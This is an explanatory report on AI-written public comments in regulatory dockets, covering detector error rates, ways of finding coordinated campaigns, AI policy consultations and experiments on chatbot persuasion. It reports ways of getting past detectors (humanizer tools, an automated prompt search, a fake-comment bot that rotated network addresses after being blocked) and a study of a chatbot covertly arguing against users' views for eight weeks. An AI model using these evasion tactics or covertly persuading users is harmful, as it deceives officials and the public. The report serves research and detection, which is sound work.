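Older free tools are much less accurate. In Jabarian and Imas' audit, an open-source detector built to recognise GPT-2 wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human texts as AI-written, depending on the genre. A campaigner who runs an opponent's comments through such a tool can find false evidence of an AI campaign in almost any docket.

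**Short comments.** Weiss's fakes were roughly 75 to 100 words long, and many real comments are a sentence or two. The closest match in Jabarian and Imas' audit is a set of Amazon reviews averaging about 80 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the human reviews, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4 percent. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5 percent for restaurant reviews, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. A comment such as "Please NO restrictions", which a real person sent to the Idaho docket, contains very little text for a detector to analyze.

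Researchers disagree about whether a comment that a person drafted and a chatbot polished counts as AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) counted any text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model had barely changed it. In one of the paper's datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of 2 percent of the words. Under this definition, the best models tested correctly classified about 80 percent of such texts. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after heavier editing, so the paper did not score it on these cases. A comment whose grammar a chatbot had fixed could therefore count as AI prose under one definition and human prose under the other.

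**Disguised text.** "Humanizers" are programs that rewrite AI text to get past detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. Epoch AI tested another disguise by showing models five passages by a particular author and asking for something new in the same style. The three detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the results, although they had caught almost everything written from a plain prompt. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 25 percent of it.

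In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) used an automated search to find a prompt that would defeat the detector Pangram. Its detection rate on their rewritten scientific abstracts fell from 96 to 27 percent. Detectors are therefore better at catching people who don't try to evade them. An ordinary citizen with a chatbot wouldn't go to the trouble of searching for such a prompt, but a contractor planning to file 50,000 fake comments might.

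Detectors learn patterns in the output of existing models, so they can miss text written by a new one. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34 percent of its output as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested whether detectors trained on each company's earlier models could catch text from its next one. The test used 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and rewrites of them by 23 models. The detectors caught more than 85 percent of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 newer models, but only 27 percent of those by GPT-5 and 4 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, although it wrongly flagged just one of 5,000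 human abstracts.

Running many detectors together can wrongly flag a lot of human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 of their own detectors, one for each AI model, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. The combination caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged one in eight human abstracts. Rechecking comments with an updated detector may help more. Comments stay in a docket, so a researcher can do this months later, although the agency may have made its decision by then.

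**Non-native English.** The evidence on detector accuracy is thinnest for people writing in English as a second language, who also have some of the best reasons to use a chatbot. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that Pangram's May 2026 version made fewer false accusations against non-native writers than earlier ones, but gives no rate. Most of the human texts in these tests came from journalists, novelists, scientists and other fluent writers, so the tests' very low false positive rates may not apply to an immigrant small-business owner. Pangram 4 caught only 71 percent of the machine-written text in a benchmark of languages other than English, a weakness that matters more for a European consultation than an American one.

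General-purpose chatbots have recently become good detectors too. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, gave ten models a simple prompt and 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. Chatbots can also be cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

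Unlike Pangram, the chatbots explain their verdicts and quote the passages they relied on. An official could show such an explanation to an accused commenter, but the explanation may be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes classified a text as human and cited as proof a date in the text from before language models existed. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy in classifying the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent when it used this reasoning.

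None of these tests used regulatory comments whose true authors were known. Comments filed before 2019 would be good for measuring false positives, since hardly anyone was using language models to write to agencies then.

### Why one flag in six can be wrong

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and AI wrote 500 of them. A detector that catches 95 percent of AI text will flag 475 of those. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it will also flag 95 of the 9,500 human comments, so one in six of the 570 flagged comments will be human-written. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it will flag only nine or ten human comments, and about one flag in fifty will be wrong.

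A larger share of flags is wrong when AI wrote fewer of the comments, because the detector makes fewer correct flags and has slightly more human-written comments to flag by mistake. If *p* is the share of comments that AI wrote, *t* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]. The table applies this formula to a docket of 10,000 comments and a detector that catches 95 percent of AI text.

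| AI-written comments | Wrong flags if *f* is 1% | Wrong flags if *f* is 0.1% | Wrong flags if *f* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 51% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 51% | 10% |

If a docket contains ten AI-written comments and the detector has a 1 percent false positive rate, more than nine out of ten comments it flags were written by people, even though it classifies 99 percent of the docket correctly.

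The best detectors seem to belong in the right-hand column for long, fluent texts, but not for short comments. Jabarian and Imas measured a false positive rate of 0.5 percent for Pangram on reviews of about 80 words. At that rate, one flag in eleven would be wrong in a docket with 500 AI-written comments.

In the two FCC dockets that the Technology Policy Institute checked, Pangram labelled two of 144 comments as fully AI-generated. If people had written all 144, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would still flag one or two on average, so two flags would not be evidence of AI use. But Nakajima and Mizuno found a false positive rate of one in 5,000 for Pangram. At that rate, even one false flag would be unlikely, so both labels are probably right.

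The table is based on the assumption that the detector's mistakes are random, but they may not be. If a campaign group's human-written form letter looks like AI text, the detector will flag every copy. A thousand supporters would be wrongly accused because of one mistake, and the number of flags would look like strong evidence against them. Grouping identical comments before running the detector avoids this problem.

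A low detection rate also makes the results less accurate. If the 500 AI-written comments came from a new model and the detector caught only 34 percent of them, as Pangram did with GPT-5.4, it would flag 170 and miss 330. At a 1 percent false positive rate, more than a third of the comments it flagged would then be human-written.

### Signs of coordination

Investigators can also look for links between comments, which may reveal a campaign whoever or whatever wrote the text.

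The time of submission is the easiest clue to check. Thousands of comments in an hour, or a steady flow through the night, suggest a program. But a genuine campaign can also cause a sudden rush, and a patient operator can avoid an obvious pattern. Weiss's program waited a random time, from seconds to minutes, between comments so that they would look more like they came from different people.

Network addresses can show that many comments came from one place. Weiss sent 897 comments from a single address before Medicaid.gov stopped accepting them. It isn't clear whether the agency or a company that helped run the site blocked them. Weiss's program then sent the other 104 through 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and wasn't blocked again. Legitimate commenters can also share an address, for example in an office or on a campus. Outsiders usually can't check addresses because agencies don't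 publish them.

Comparing the texts requires no private data. The fake net neutrality comments of 2017 relied on swapping synonyms. Weiss reproduces one sentence with eight parts and three options for each, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. The sentence came from a campaign of 1.3 million comments, so each version would have appeared about 200 times if the program had used them evenly.

MinHash, a common method for finding near-duplicates, breaks each comment into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two comments share. "AI rules will hurt small businesses" and "AI rules will hurt small firms" each contain four runs of three words. They share three of the five different runs between them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

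Comparing every pair in a docket of a million comments would take about 500 billion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of that work by turning each comment into a short list of numbers. A formula called a hash function assigns a number to every run of words in a comment, and the program keeps only the smallest. The chance that two comments have the same smallest number equals their similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, and the share of matching numbers is a good estimate of that similarity. It can then sort comments by parts of their lists and compare only those that match in at least one part.

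*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash to group near-identical comments among 42.3 million sent to 44 federal agencies, 30.6 million of them to the FCC. This made it possible to analyse representative comments from each group instead of every copy. The groups don't show whether the senders were real, since a lawful mass comment campaign also consists of near-identical letters.

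MinHash fails if a language model rewords each comment thoroughly. "AI laws will damage small firms" means almost the same as the earlier examples but shares no three-word sequence with either, so its similarity to both is zero.

Embeddings are better suited to reworded text. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The three sentences about AI rules would be close together, but so would the comments of three shopkeepers who had never met but had the same worry. Everyone in a docket is writing about the same proposal, so a tight group may reflect a shared opinion. An analyst also has to choose a similarity threshold again.

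The structure of an argument can be a more specific clue. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to extract 13.6 million separate claims from their comments. An investigator could use a similar method to look for comments that make the same five points in the same order, or repeat the same unusual mistake. However, real supporters working from a campaign's talking points would show the same patterns, and an operator could tell a model to give each fake person different arguments.

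Spangher and colleagues also found that models' comments on proposed rules tended to be more general than people's, with fewer citations and less personal experience. These differences are weak evidence about any single comment, because many real people send one vague sentence, and even GPT-2 generated comments about made-up relatives with medical problems.

Ren and colleagues combined style with similarity across a batch. They trained their detector on known human texts and the unlabelled batch, so that it would pick out whatever in the batch did not resemble the human texts. It caught 93 percent of the disguised abstracts, compared with Pangram's 27 percent. The method works because many texts from the same model, given the same instructions, share habits that are hard to see in any one of them. In a docket, however, the method could mistake copies of a human-written form letter for AI,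 because they would also stand out from ordinary human writing. Changes in how people write over time can cause the same error. A different method, trained on scientific abstracts from 2010, estimated that AI had written 15 percent of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true figure was probably close to zero.

An agency can contact a sample of the people named on comments and ask whether they agreed to the comments filed in their names. If 5 percent of the names in a docket are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false name, but this assumes everyone answers. At Southern California's response rate of about 3 percent, an agency would have to contact about 2,000 people to hear from 60, and those who replied might not be typical. Someone who invented a commenter could also confirm the comment from an email account set up in that name. Even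 honest answers don't show whether AI wrote the text, since someone who used a chatbot can truthfully say the comment is theirs.

### Watermarks and company records

AI companies could make detection easier by adding a watermark to their models' text. A language model chooses each word from several plausible ones. The watermark uses a secret key to favour some of these words slightly, and anyone with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. A short comment contains few choices, so the result is less certain. Rewording the text also weakens the watermark, and someone running an open-weight model can turn it off.

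A provider can also search its logs for the text of a suspicious comment, which is roughly how OpenAI connected its Chinese users to posts on X. But an investigator first has to know which company to ask. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the right company for nearly all texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It was right for only 35 percent of texts by models from eight other developers, and it attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. An investigator who relied on that attribution could ask Anthropic for records that don't exist, or accuse its customers of a campaign they had nothing to do with. Even a correct answer identifies only the developer of a model that millions of people use.

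### Did anyone mean it?

Desai and colleagues also tested whether models can tell who came up with a text's ideas, not just who wrote the prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written the prose, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a human 99 percent of the time. For public comments, a test like this might distinguish a resident who wanted help expressing an objection from one who asked a chatbot to think of one.

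But both residents may sincerely oppose the rule, and supporters who sign a campaign's form letter supply neither the ideas nor the prose. Similarly, the Technology Policy Institute's post about the FCC dockets discloses that Claude wrote all of it from prompts by the institute's president, Scott Wallsten. A detector would be correct to label the post AI-generated, but the institute still stands behind it.

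A comment labeled "human-written" may not express anyone's real opinion. In 2017, vendors forged net neutrality comments without using a language model.

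## Who comments on AI policy, and how much of it is written by AI?

Artists, companies and campaign groups have sent governments thousands of comments on AI policy, and any fake comments go into the same record. As far as is publicly known, nobody has measured how much of any AI policy docket was written by language models. The closest measurements come from consultations on satellites, telephone networks and student aid.

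### 10,068 responses to the White House

On February 6, 2025, the White House's science office asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a national strategy that President Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. The office published more than 10,000 responses in April. The White House (2025) said the number of responses reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort the 10,068 responses. According to its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 of them, or about 93 percent, came from individuals. About 95 percent of the individuals' responses concerned copyright, and many discussed the effect on artists. Over 90 percent were negative, extremely short and, in IFP's view, without policy substance. About 40 percent were anonymous or carried an obvious pseudonym.

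*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes 463 responses that contained no detailed recommendations. The main complaint was that AI companies had stolen creative work. Many respondents also called AI overhyped or feared for jobs and the environment. They wanted stronger legal protections, stricter regulation or a halt to AI development.

Most technology companies wanted fewer rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for a federal law that would override state laws, and Andreessen Horowitz opposed burdens based on "speculative fear". IBM preferred voluntary assessments to mandatory outside audits. Anthropic, by contrast, said the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. IFP found that the leading AI developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided civil rights,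 ethics and evidence of risks.

Advocacy groups raised the subjects the developers had avoided. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable bias audits, and EFF wanted public consultation before government agencies bought AI tools. A Harvard group warned in its response that AI could "manufacture consensus".

The finished plan took up several requests from organisations. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the plan promised investment in the energy grid and more collaboration between government and business. The plan also went further than commenters had suggested by promising faster permits for data centres and chip factories, partly through weaker environmental rules. But *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), a study of copyright and academic publishing, found that the plan did not mention copyright,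 which nearly 9,000 people had written about.

This does not prove that the companies' comments changed the plan. In its request for information, the administration had already said that the plan should sustain American dominance in AI and spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. With those goals, it might have written much the same plan even if nobody had commented.

People chose whether to respond, and artists had a strong reason to. The responses are therefore not a representative snapshot of American opinion on AI, although Carvão and colleagues call them one. A survey of randomly chosen Americans would be very unlikely to find 95 percent preoccupied with copyright.

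The published record may also leave out the best evidence of a campaign, such as thousands of copies of the same letter. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the federal office that collected the responses removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions before publishing the rest. The office does not say how many it removed.

### What counts as a substantive comment?

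Researchers disagree about how many of these comments are worth studying. IFP dismissed over 90 percent of the individuals' responses as non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 responses (less than 5 percent of the total), including one that read, in full, "Please bring some data centers to Utah!"

Tran and colleagues filtered their collection of 13,698 comments from 40 federal AI dockets more strictly. They dropped 10,452 comments for being under two pages long, including 8,327 by individuals. They then removed supporting documents, files with little readable text, and exact or near copies within a docket. That left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the original.

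Tran and colleagues downloaded some of the comments in bulk from the site that hosts the Action Plan responses, so the Action Plan consultation probably supplied almost three-quarters of their original collection. If it did, the other 39 dockets averaged fewer than 100 comments each. Three hundred fake comments would barely change the Action Plan's record, but they could outnumber all the real comments in a typical AI docket. Marcum and Paine write that federal rules on any subject rarely receive 100,000 or more comments.

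Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that commenters gave to regulators. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

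These results count against the theory that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information. But trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited many more laws and government documents than the companies did, so companies may leave that work to them. A citation count also misses evidence without a formal source, such as a company's account of its own safety tests or a teacher's description of an AI system in a classroom.

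More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, so citing more sources does not make a commenter disinterested. Thirty-eight organisations, including civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations, made 55 percent of these self-citations. Companies cited their own research less often than universities did, but 64 percent of the companies' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review.

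Tran and colleagues reasonably left out short comments and mass campaigns, because earlier research suggested that short comments rarely contain substantive information and that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. But the remaining comments cannot be used to measure astroturfing, which often relies on short messages from supposed individuals or many versions of the same text.

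The filters would also miss more careful fakes. If a contractor used a language model to write 50 three-page comments, each with its own argument and wording, all 50 would count as substantive. Tran and colleagues did not run a detector, so they could not have identified these comments as AI-written.

One pair of comments they removed shows how hard it is to judge a campaign by its text. In the first, "an everyday American" who works as an artist in animation objects to copyright exemptions for AI companies. In the second, "an everyday American" with a small business makes the same objection in nearly the same words. Two real people may have filled in a template, or one person may have invented both commenters, and either could have been done without a language model.

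### Two measurements from other subjects

In the two telecommunications dockets that the Technology Policy Institute checked, Pangram rated 131 of the 144 comments, or 91 percent, as fully human-written. Eleven others contained some text that looked AI-written. It rated the remaining two as fully AI-generated, and one of those came from an individual, although most commenters were companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations.

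*30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes was Likely AI* (Lambert, 2026) reports a much larger figure for comments to the US Education Department about student aid. Lambert is the marketing director of Originality.ai, which sells the detector used in the analysis. The detector classed 215 of 707 comments as likely AI-written. The analysis left out another 417 comments, most or all because they had fewer than 100 words. If people wrote all of those without AI, the share for the whole docket would fall to 19 percent.

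Lambert gives no false positive rate for these comments. In Epoch AI's test, the company's detector wrongly flagged about 4 percent of passages by well-known writers. An error rate that low could not explain a result of 30 percent, so many of the commenters probably used AI. But the detector may make more mistakes on letters from students and college staff than on published prose.

Lambert's conclusion that AI text is concentrated in the most important policy areas is much weaker. It is based on the finding that about 84 percent of flagged comments contained words related to student aid eligibility, but the analysis does not report how many human-written comments did. Flagged comments were also longer, averaging 250 words compared with 185, which makes them more likely to contain any given keyword.

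Neither result shows how many comments were fake, since honest commenters have reasons to use chatbots too. For *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) ran a survey experiment in which people wrote public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and the comments written with its help were rated higher in quality. It did not help people understand the policy.

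Widespread AI use could still change which arguments officials hear, even if every commenter is honest. Spangher and colleagues prompted language models to suggest changes to proposed rules, then compared the answers with real comments. The answers mostly matched points made by businesses and government bodies, and seldom those made by unions, advocates or individuals. Prompting a model to adopt a persona did not fix this. A worker who asks a chatbot what to say about a rule may therefore send in an argument that suits an employer better.

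Neither the 9 percent nor the 30 percent figure is a reliable estimate for comments on AI policy. The telecommunications comments came largely from organisations with professional staff, while the education figure covers only longer comments and comes from a different detector. People who comment on AI may also differ from other commenters in how much they use chatbots. Employees of AI companies probably use them more than most people do, but illustrators who consider them a form of theft may refuse to use them. People with the illustrators' concerns were by far the larger group in the Action Plan responses.

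### Other consultations on AI

There also seems to be no study using AI-text detectors on responses to an AI policy consultation in Britain, Canada or the European Union. The available official accounts mostly describe who responded or what they wanted.

Britain's consultation on copyright and AI drew over 11,500 responses. About 10,000 people and organisations used the government's online form, and 88 percent of them favoured stronger copyright protection, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm attributes the result to a well-coordinated campaign in which prominent rights holders openly took part. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that the government partly attributed the result to the large number of responses from creators and creative industries. The lopsided result is less suspicious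 because the campaign's organisers were public and their supporters had an obvious interest.

Canada's October 2025 consultation on its AI strategy had over 11,300 participants, who gave more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. The government used four language models to read the answers and identify common themes, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) criticised what the official summary left out. BetaKit's keyword analysis, *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, found that participants were as concerned about AI's harms as excited about its economic benefits. The public debate was about how well AI had read the answers, and there appears to be no published estimate of how many answers were AI-generated.

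The mix of respondents can differ between countries without any manipulation. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and attributed the differences partly to how governments asked for views. In Australia, 36 percent of respondents were individuals and 24 percent were firms, a very different mix from the Action Plan's. An unusual number of individuals or companies is therefore poor evidence of astroturfing.

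In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for information about the security of AI agents. It received over 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. The abstract of *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that agents create new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. It does not mention AI-written or duplicate comments. Such agreement is unsurprising among security specialists, but it could also have arisen if several of them had asked the same chatbot for a first draft.

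### A study that would fill the gap

Researchers could start by running a detector on AI dockets from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, where almost every flag would be false.

Other researchers have used this method on different kinds of text. The Pew Research Center ran a version of Pangram on 490,000 web pages. It flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from before ChatGPT and 9.35 percent of those from January 2026, so the increase of about eight percentage points is a better estimate of AI use than the raw figure. On .gov pages, the early rate was about 0.4 percent. Because the early rate varies with the type of text, a study of AI dockets should take its baseline from similar comments rather than from novels or news articles. *The New Pro Se* (2026) applies the same method to complaints that people file in federal court without a lawyer, counting only the increase in AI-like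 drafting above the level found before chatbots were widely available.

For AI policy, the baseline could include the 2021 comments to NIST on its planned AI risk framework and to US bank regulators on AI in finance. The newer group could include the Action Plan responses, the NIST docket on agents and the comments on the FTC's 2026 proposal. The docket on agents is especially useful because NIST said in the Federal Register (2026) that it would post relevant comments unaltered. Researchers should count the comment texts rather than rely on the totals on Regulations.gov, because of the loophole that Marcum and Haddad found in those totals.

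The first step would be to group identical and nearly identical comments and run the detector once on each distinct text. If *q* is the share of new comments it flags, *f* is its false positive rate on the old ones and *t* is the share of AI-written comments it catches, the estimated share that AI wrote is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

The estimated share of AI-written comments in the higher education docket depends on the detector's false positive rate, *f*. The detector flagged 30.4 percent of the comments. If it catches 90 percent of AI text and *f* is 4 percent, AI wrote about 31 percent of the comments. If *f* is 15 percent, the estimate falls to about 21 percent.

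Researchers need many old comments to measure a very low false positive rate. If the detector flagged none of 3,000, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 0.1 percent. The early AI dockets may not contain that many suitable comments, so the study might have to add some on a related subject, such as online privacy.

To estimate *t*, researchers would need comments they knew were written by AI. They could ask current models to answer the same government questions, with instructions ranging from "fix my grammar" to "write as an angry nurse and avoid sounding like AI". They should report the catch rate for each instruction separately, because nobody knows which kind of instruction real commenters use most.

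They should also report results by length, because most of the individuals' responses to the Action Plan were extremely short. They could therefore learn a good deal about organisations and people who write long letters, but much less about the brief personal messages that are easiest to fake. Small dockets would cause a similar problem. If AI wrote 5 percent of the roughly 80 comments on agents, that would be only four, so researchers would have to combine several dockets to get a reliable figure.

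Finally, to learn anything about astroturfing, the researchers would have to contact a random sample of flagged and unflagged commenters and ask whether they had agreed to the comments and whether anyone had organised or paid for them. For the Action Plan, they could also request the duplicates that officials removed before publication. But they could not contact most of the roughly 3,700 individuals who responded anonymously or under an obvious pseudonym.

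## Can AI-written messages change what people think about AI rules?

A chatbot can move the policy views of someone who agrees to talk with it by about 13 points on a 100-point scale in 15 minutes. Most of the change fades within months, and a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks hardly changed anyone's mind. No published experiment appears to have tested AI-written messages about AI regulation, so any estimate of their effect must come from experiments on other policies.

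### What Americans already think

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In an October 2026 survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 86 percent of Democrats, 68 percent of Republicans and even 73 percent of daily AI users took this view. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less.

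The size of the majority depends on the question. In a Vanderbilt University poll in March, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). But in a Fox News poll in May, 77 percent of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

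A campaign against new rules would therefore have to change many people's minds, while a campaign for them could mainly try to make people who already agree care more. Navigator Research found that only 21 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, so many people could still come to care more. That share had tripled since December, but 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living.

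Opinion is also less settled than the majorities suggest. Someone who wants more regulation might prefer one federal law or fifty state ones, so the super PAC Leading the Future could win support for overriding state laws without persuading anyone that AI needs fewer rules. Messages could also appeal to distrust of government. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent of the 2,140 adults polled in September trusted neither party to handle AI well.

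### Chatbots against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the four experiments, in which the chatbots and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Compared with that group, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot moved about 13 points towards the proposal, and those who talked to a human persuader moved between 5 and 10.

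| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control | Chatbots' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
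| The same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues they expected to argue best. The chatbots were also better at winning over opponents, which a campaign against AI rules would need to do. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

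The chatbots' advantage seems to come from volume. A chatbot's average reply was 294 words long and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were very poor at noticing which partners had made things up.

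A social media post or a letter to the editor has room for only a few claims, so it loses much of this advantage.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a chatbot gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7 pence more. This shows that a chatbot can affect what people do as well as what they tell a researcher, though the extra donation was small and came from a bonus rather than from money participants already had.

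Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. In an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month.

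This fading matters less in a consultation than in an election, because people can send a comment while they are still persuaded, and it stays in the docket after the opinion has faded. The closest evidence is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. But the methods that changed attitudes most were not necessarily the best at getting people to act. Conversations with a lot of information were less effective at producing action, so the 13-point result cannot be used to predict how many people would write to a regulator.

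### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of those participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone might argue with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

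The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are not necessarily a larger effect than Hackenburg and colleagues' 13, because the 21 describes people changing sides and the 13 describes an average movement along a scale.

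At least two things could explain the covert chatbot's failure. The policy may rarely have come up, since most people don't use a chatbot to discuss economics. Or the chatbot, to avoid being noticed, may have had to argue too gently to be persuasive. Either would be a problem for a company that wanted its assistant to turn users against AI rules. The company could make the chatbot raise the subject more often, but then users would be more likely to notice.

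A one-point shift could still matter in a close vote, and producing it across hundreds of millions of users would cost far less than canvassing. But the gain would be small relative to the risk of a scandal, and because two-thirds of Americans want more regulation, one point would not change the majority view.

People who ask a chatbot about a political question start the conversation themselves, so their experience might be closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

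### Why a post is not a conversation

To be persuaded by a message, people have to receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots. Most experiments pay people to receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. The known campaigns in the AI debate mostly failed to reach people in the first place, because hardly anyone read the articles on Acutus or the Chinese accounts' complaints about data centres.

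If a fake letter shifts each reader's opinion by ten points, but only one in a thousand of its intended audience reads it, the average shift across that audience is a hundredth of a point. To increase that average, the campaign needs more readers, and using a language model to write the letter does not ensure that more people will open it.

Written messages can change readers' views. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes moved views by almost 10 points.

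Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a conversation is than a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found chatbots 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed message, which implies that the fixed message moved people by about 7 points. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to the reader was much more persuasive than a single generic text. If they are right, a contractor has little reason to build a detailed profile of each voter, and the main danger is a generic message sent cheaply to many people.

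People outside studies also read differently from paid participants. Someone scrolling through X can stop reading after a few words, and the next post may argue the opposite. A news article might be more persuasive if readers trust the site or a politician repeats it. A form letter is aimed at an official and doesn't need to change any citizen's mind.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In another study, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. The shift was larger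 on a less partisan ballot measure, so views on AI rules may also be easier to move, because they are less tied to party loyalty.

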